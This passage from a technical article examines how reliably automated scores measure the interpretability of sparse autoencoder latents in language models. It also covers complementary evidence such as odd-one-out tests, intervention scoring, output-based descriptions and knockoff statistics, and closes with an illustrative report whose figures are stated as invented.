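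This check did not include the automated interpretability score, because the artificial activations do not come from text and leave an explainer nothing to read. How well the score agrees with the true directions is therefore unknown. This matters because SAEs can miss many features even in simple settings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when SAEs were trained on artificial data in which some features were much more common than others, three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

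Chanin tested whether the interpretability score distinguishes early from late training, and one SAE from another. The first experiment followed four deliberately different SAEs for Gemma 2 2B through 1.5 billion tokens of training. The score rose during training for all four, as a measure of quality should.

The interpretability score was less good at separating the four SAEs. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by how much each score fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 1.8 for interpretability, 14.2 for reconstruction error, and between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, a test of how well small groups of latents predict labelled concepts across 113 datasets.

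Chanin says that at such low ratios, picking a winner from one checkpoint is "roughly a coin flip". A ratio of 1.8 is somewhat better than that. If both the true differences and the fluctuations follow bell curves, a single checkpoint will rank a random pair of SAEs correctly with probability

$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{1.8} \approx 0.84$$

The chance is lower for SAEs that are more alike, which are the ones researchers usually compare when they refine a design. Chanin's second experiment used four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one training setting. Chanin trained each from three random starts and recorded scores at nine points in training. The sources of variation in the interpretability score were:

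| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| The variant | 16% |
| The random start | 11% |
| Changes between points in the same training run | 72% |

The last share includes real improvement during training as well as noise. In a simulation where the scores were pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 10% only about 2% of the time, so the interpretability score probably reflected some difference between the variants. Chanin counts this as weak evidence and sets the threshold for a reliable signal at 20%. The highest-scoring variant also was not the same for all three random starts, so someone who trained each variant once could have chosen a different winner depending on the start.

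### How large a difference has to be

The threshold of 0.016 applies to SAEBench's default of 1,000 latents, and many studies score far fewer. A standard deviation of 0.004 for an average over 1,000 latents implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 for individual latents. This is close to the roughly 0.12 in the random-transformer study by Heap and colleagues, though that study used a different test. If most of the noise comes from the choice of latents, the threshold grows as the sample shrinks:

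| Latents scored per SAE | Standard deviation of the average | Smallest reliable difference, one run each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.062 |

The estimate for 200 latents is close to the 0.01 that Chanin measured with samples of that size. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also used 200 latents per SAE. If its scores are equally noisy, the true gap between the SAEs that scored 0.88 and 0.90 could be zero or more than 0.04, so the result does not reliably show a difference or prove equality.

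By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs of the test for each SAE lowers the threshold from 3.93 to 2.27 times the standard deviation, or about 0.009 with 1,000 latents. (The paper gives a multiplier of 1.6, which is too low for its formula.) But rescoring an SAE cannot remove the effect of chance on its training. To show that one training method produces more interpretable latents than another, researchers need to train several SAEs with each method and find a gap between the methods that is large compared with the variation between random starts.

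Comparing two SAEs also requires scoring them with exactly the same test. The Gemma SAE with about 16,000 latents averaged 0.820 when Chanin scored 1,000 latents per run, but 0.790 in the experiment with 200. The SAE was the same, yet the gap is larger than sampling noise should produce and nearly twice the threshold for a reliable difference. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between scores in separate papers is therefore not enough to rank their SAEs.

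How much a small difference means also depends on the test's scale. On Chanin's smaller version of the test, a fully trained SAE scored about 0.10 higher than random weights, so a gap of 0.016 is about a sixth of the gain from training.

A difference that passes the threshold may not mean that one SAE has better directions. The scores of the two Gemma SAEs in Chanin's repeated runs differ by 0.019, well beyond the noise for averages of five runs. The wider dictionary scored higher, as is common on this test. Tian and colleagues found that wider SAEs also had lower average sensitivity, so latents that are easier to describe may miss more of the text they seem to represent.

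## Evidence that can supplement a score

A latent can get a low score just because its explanation is poor. It can get a high score when the explanation is too broad, the model doesn't use the concept, or the latent matches a concept only by chance. Each problem requires different evidence.

### Scoring without an explanation

The odd-one-out test from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* does not use an explainer. The judge sees five passages and picks the one that does not activate the latent. Markers show where the latent is active in the other four, and the odd passage has a similar number of markers on random tokens. Because nobody has to put the latent's meaning into words, latents that people understand from examples but can't easily describe can still score well.

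Language models can take the odd-one-out test in place of people. On 56 latents, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a correlation of 0.84 with people's accuracy, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.50 for detection scores. The comparison somewhat favours the odd-one-out test, because Claude and the people did the same task. The people had also written the study, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent.

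A list of concepts cannot pass as an explanation here, but a latent with two meanings can still do well. Take the latent that is active equally often on recipes and tax law, and suppose that the judge always picks a passage unlike any of the others. If the four activating passages are all on one topic, or split evenly between the two, only the fifth stands out. If they split three to one, two passages stand out and the judge has to guess. The expected accuracy is

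$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{3}{8} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

This is higher than the 65% that people averaged on real latents, so an accuracy of 0.75 does not rule out a second meaning. A high accuracy also does not show that the model learned anything. For example, a random transformer's latent for "vegetables" would be very easy, because the same word is marked in all four activating passages.

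The same study tried a method that needs less compute, called example embedding scoring. A model with only 22 million parameters turns passages into vectors, and the score measures whether a new activating passage is closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. The score's correlation with people's accuracy was only 0.48. The researchers suspect that so small a model cannot use the markers on the tokens where the latent is active, so it compares whole passages and gives those tokens little weight.

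### Near-miss examples

An explanation that is too broad gives wrong predictions on text that contains the concept but does not activate the latent. Random text rarely includes such examples, so Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for them in text that activates another latent with a similar direction.

Another option is to write the test sentences. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of preliminary research notes, describes a contrastive test that starts from about a hundred concepts, such as sarcasm, the taste of coffee and sham elections in a dictatorship. For each concept, a language model writes one sentence that involves it and a second that does not but is otherwise as similar as possible. The test uses latents that are active on only one sentence of a pair. Claude sees examples of text that activates the latent and has to say which of the two sentences also activates it.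 Guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers had often found latents that were active on one sentence but not another, although the latent's interpretation fitted both equally well. A "flower" latent, for example, might respond to a description of one kind of flower and not to another. A judge using the interpretation "flowers" can only guess in such a case, so this inconsistency lowers the score. But the test leaves out every pair on which the latent is inactive for both sentences, so a sarcasm latent that misses most sarcastic sentences is not penalized for pairs in which it misses both.

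A second test in the notes checks whether a judge can tell two latents apart. Claude receives the strongest examples of both and predicts which latent a new passage is more likely to activate. This is useful because SAEs contain clusters of latents that seem to have the same meaning but activate in different contexts. The test is much easier with random pairs of latents than with similar ones, for the same reason that random text is easy to reject.

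Anthropic used these tests to compare SAE designs. The newer designs scored better than the standard one, but the tests could not reliably distinguish between the newer designs. The researchers had chosen their measures partly because the measures improved as the training loss fell, so the results are not a fully independent check on whether a lower loss makes latents more interpretable.

Puri and colleagues use natural text instead of constructed pairs. A language model rates whether each passage expresses the described concept clearly, partially or not at all. The purity score ignores the partial cases, which probably include many near misses. These cases are also hard to rate, so a test built on near misses needs a capable judge. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clear, but only 45% of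 those it rated as partial.

Their clarity measure, described earlier, catches broad explanations in a different way. If AUROC is the chance that a text written from the description activates the latent more strongly than a random natural one, then

$$\text{clarity} = |2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1|$$

Average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the dictionary grew from about 16,000 latents to 65,000. This fits Gao and colleagues' prediction that broad explanations become a bigger problem as latents become more specific.

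Selecting for a high simulation score does not ensure high clarity or purity. Puri and colleagues examined neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using descriptions from a model trained to write ones with high simulation scores. The top 10% of neurons by simulation score were only marginally better than average on clarity and were worse than average on purity.

### Why effects on the output are separate evidence

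Finding out what a latent does in the model requires looking at its effects on later computation, which neither the odd-one-out test nor near misses can reveal. Bricken and colleagues point out that these effects are a kind of validation, because the SAE's training never uses them. For example, a latent that is active on Arabic script may also make Arabic characters more likely to come next, a match the SAE was not trained to produce.

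Measuring a latent's effect on the model's output also tests its decoder direction, which does not affect an automated interpretability score. This test would have detected Chanin's shuffling of the decoder directions, because each latent would have had another latent's effect.

A matching effect still does not prove that the model uses the latent as a unit. The model has to predict Arabic characters in Arabic text, so its activation vectors there already make those characters more likely. The average of those vectors would probably promote them too, without being a feature in any special sense.

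Bricken and colleagues checked latents' effects on the model's output in three ways. First, in the test described earlier, Claude used explanations to predict promoted tokens and did better for latents than for neurons. Second, the researchers removed a latent's contribution (ablation) and measured how the probability of each next token changed. Third, they held a latent at a high value while the model wrote text (pinning). With the Arabic latent pinned, the model wrote in Arabic script.

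Ablating a latent on ordinary text shows what it contributes at its normal strength, while pinning it at a high value shows only what its direction can do at that strength.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues turned such experiments into a score. They take passages that activate the latent and cut each one off at the first activating token. The model then continues the passage twice, once normally and once with the latent strengthened. If z is the explanation, the score is

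$$S = \mathrm{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

Here p is the probability that a scoring model gives the explanation after reading the text, and E is the average over passages. If a typical steered text raises this probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3.

A strong enough intervention can make almost any direction look interpretable, because the model will repeat the same few tokens whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions of equal strength, adjusting each one until it changes the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also use latents from a random SAE and explanations shuffled among the latents as baselines.

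In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the trained SAE's latents scored higher than random ones, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. Many latents with poor fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe. The latent for words about reputation comes from this layer. In early layers, all latents had low intervention scores, probably because those layers are far from the output, so a low score there is only weak evidence that a latent does nothing.

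This method shows the explainer only which tokens become more likely when the latent is strengthened. A high score therefore shows that the latent's effect has a simple description, but not that the usual explanation, written from activating text, predicts the effect.

### Whether the two descriptions agree

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used the same test for both kinds of description. They steered a model with one latent, then separately with each of two random others, and collected 12 texts for each latent. A judge read a description of the first latent and tried to pick the set of texts it had produced. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

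Descriptions written from activating text usually did worse on this test than descriptions written from the latent's effects, and better on a test of which text activates the latent. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results overall. On the output test, the best descriptions reached about 66% for SAEs trained on the residual stream and 45% to 50% for SAEs trained on a single component of each layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Suppose that a share g of descriptions lets the judge choose correctly and that the judge guesses for the rest. Then

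$$\text{accuracy} = g + \frac{1 - g}{3}$$

An accuracy of 66% implies that about half of the descriptions captured the latent's effect, and 45% to 50% implies only 18% to 25%.

One of the output-based methods takes very little compute. It multiplies a latent's direction by the matrix that the language model uses to turn its final activation vector into a score for each possible next token. The result shows which tokens the latent directly promotes or suppresses, and an explainer can summarize the list. The other method runs the model on a few random prompts, strengthens the latent and records which tokens' scores change most.

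Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on activating text with descriptions based on promoted tokens for 100 latents. They used only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept, and for another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. One latent is active on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. An accurate description of when a latent is active can therefore be a poor guide to what it does.

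Output-based descriptions can also cover latents that have no score because they never activate in the sample. The researchers used these descriptions and the tokens the latents promote to write prompts for 1,850 latents listed as dead. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream SAEs and 9% of those in the MLP SAEs. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, so the results do not show that these latents matter in ordinary text.

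### Reading the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe latents from their weights alone, with no text or explainer. They compare the encoder weights with each token's embedding to predict which tokens activate the latent, and compare the decoder direction with the output matrix to predict which tokens the latent promotes. A latent passes their main test if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

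On the output side, 24% of latents passed in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 26% in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. These figures depend heavily on the thresholds, because the researchers set each one at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. No more than half of that layer's latents could therefore pass, however good the SAE was. The spelling criterion also excludes latents that promote related but different words, such as the names of animals. The percentages can be used to compare layers, but not to estimate how many latents have a meaning.

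Liu and Deng then checked the predictions by ablation. They paired latents that had passed with latents that had failed but were active at the same position. Removing the passing latent had a larger effect on its predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change in the token's logit was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the failing latent. The weights therefore predict a real effect, at least on the text that activates each latent most strongly.

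Other latents mainly affect attention, which moves information between tokens. Liu and Deng used the next layer's attention weights to find latents that should change which tokens a given token attends to or how much attention it receives. Ablation confirmed these effects too, which were typically many times larger than those of comparison latents. Such a latent may not promote any recognizable tokens, so an output test based on words would miss its role.

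A latent's activity also has causes, and tracing them can explain activations that look unrelated. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, did this for transcoders. The direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one is roughly

$$f_{\text{earlier}} \times (d_{\text{earlier}} \cdot w_{\text{later}})$$

The product of the earlier latent's decoder direction d and the later latent's encoder weights w is the same for any text; only the earlier latent's activation f varies. The researchers look for unusually strong connections between latents, and for tokens whose embeddings match the later latent's encoder weights. They run these candidate tokens through the model and keep only those that activate the later latent. This produced descriptions for 59% of latents in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B.

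The method does not work for latents that depend on context, and the researchers say it cannot be applied directly to SAEs. It also does not show whether a latent reflects something the model learned, because in a transformer with random weights, the encoder weights of a latent for "vegetables" would probably match that word's embedding too.

For latents that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced which earlier tokens contributed to their activation through attention. One latent in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B was active on tokens with no obvious theme. The contributing tokens included "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggested that the latent responds to things the text has already mentioned or refers to as known. An explainer that saw only the activating tokens could easily have called it polysemantic.

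The researchers also grouped each latent's activating passages by the tokens and earlier latents that contributed to its activation. Latents averaged 1.05 groups in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7. Several groups may indicate several meanings, but the model could also have several ways to recognize one concept, so the number of groups does not directly measure polysemanticity. Steering had little effect on the output in most layers, which they attribute partly to the transcoder design.

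### Latents that match a concept by chance

A researcher who searches a large dictionary for a latent that tracks some label will usually find one. If none of 32,768 latents had any relation to the label, about 1,600 would still pass a test at the 5% significance level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each variable with an artificial counterpart.

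The study uses 4,096 movie-review sentences with positive or negative labels and the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M. Each latent gets a knockoff, a synthetic variable with the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the label. A regression then predicts the label from all 1,024 variables. If β is a latent's coefficient and β̃ is its knockoff's, the latent's statistic is

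$$W = |\beta| - |\tilde{\beta}|$$

A latent that carries no information beyond the others is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. The method selects every latent with W at or above the smallest threshold τ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W \le -\tau}{\text{number with } W \ge \tau} \le 0.1$$

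This kept 129 of the 512 latents, or 25%. If the method's assumptions hold, at most 10% of the latents it selects are false selections on average over repeated experiments, though the share could be higher in any single experiment.

The assumptions are doubtful here. The study generates knockoffs as if the latents' activations followed a joint bell curve, but a sparse latent is zero most of the time and never negative. The error rate could therefore be higher than 10%.

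A latent can fail the test without being noise or a spurious correlation, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% of latents that way. A latent for French text should fail a test about sentiment in English reviews, and a relevant latent may fail if it duplicates another latent's information. Passing is also limited evidence, because a latent for the word "terrible" would help predict sentiment even if it came from a random transformer. Knockoffs are most useful when someone has searched many latents for matches with a label and needs to know how many of those matches to trust.

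### A worked report for one SAE

Suppose researchers train an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 60 on a middle layer of a language model. They score 1,000 random latents by detection, with activating passages drawn equally from each decile of activation strength. The average balanced accuracy is 0.84. A fuller report might look like this, with all results invented for the example:

| Measurement | Result | Claim it supports |
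|---|---|---|
| Detection with random non-activating text | 0.84 | The explanations help a judge tell activating text from ordinary text |
| Recognition of activating passages, by strength | 96% in the top decile, 52% in the bottom, 74% overall | The explanations fit strong activations well but miss about half of the weakest |
| Detection with near misses | 0.67 | Many explanations are too broad |
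| Detection weighted by how often latents fire | 0.77 | Explanations are less reliable for the latents active on a typical token |
| Same procedure on a randomized model | 0.81 | Most of the score does not depend on what the model learned |
| Five repeats with new samples of latents | Standard deviation of 0.005 | The gap of 0.03 between the two models is larger than scoring noise |
| Choosing the steered text that fits the explanation | 50%, with guessing at 33% | About a quarter of the explanations also describe the latent's effect |

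The two detection scores differ only because the judge's false alarm rate differs. The judge recognizes 74% of activating passages in both cases. It wrongly accepts 6% of random passages, which gives a balanced accuracy of (0.74 + 0.94)/2 = 0.84. With near misses, it wrongly accepts 40%, and balanced accuracy falls to (0.74 + 0.60)/2 = 0.67.

The weighted score is lower because 12 of the 60 latents active on an average token come from a group of 30 dense latents, whose average score is 0.56. The other 48 have a weighted average of 0.82, so the weighted score is (48 × 0.82 + 12 × 0.56)/60 = 0.77. The dense latents barely affect the plain average because they make up under 0.1% of the dictionary.

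The SAE beats guessing by 0.34, and the random baseline accounts for 0.31 of that. The remaining 0.03 exceeds the threshold for comparing two single scores, which is about 0.02 (3.93 × 0.005). But chance in SAE training could also produce this gap, so the researchers would need to train several SAEs on each version of the language model before attributing it to what the model learned.

The output test adds more evidence, because explanations of the randomized model's latents should do no better than guessing. The test used 200 latents from the trained model, so the 50% result has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. After correcting for guessing, between 15% and 35% of the explanations describe the latent's effect.

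That range applies to the SAE as a whole. Suppose that 25% of explanations describe the latent's effect and always pass the test, while the others pass by luck a third of the time. If one particular latent passes once, the chance that its explanation really describes its effect is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times \frac{1}{3}} = 0.5$$

If a latent passes three independent tests, with new texts and new comparison latents each time, the chance rises to 0.9. Anyone making a claim about a single latent should therefore test it repeatedly, whatever its SAE's average.
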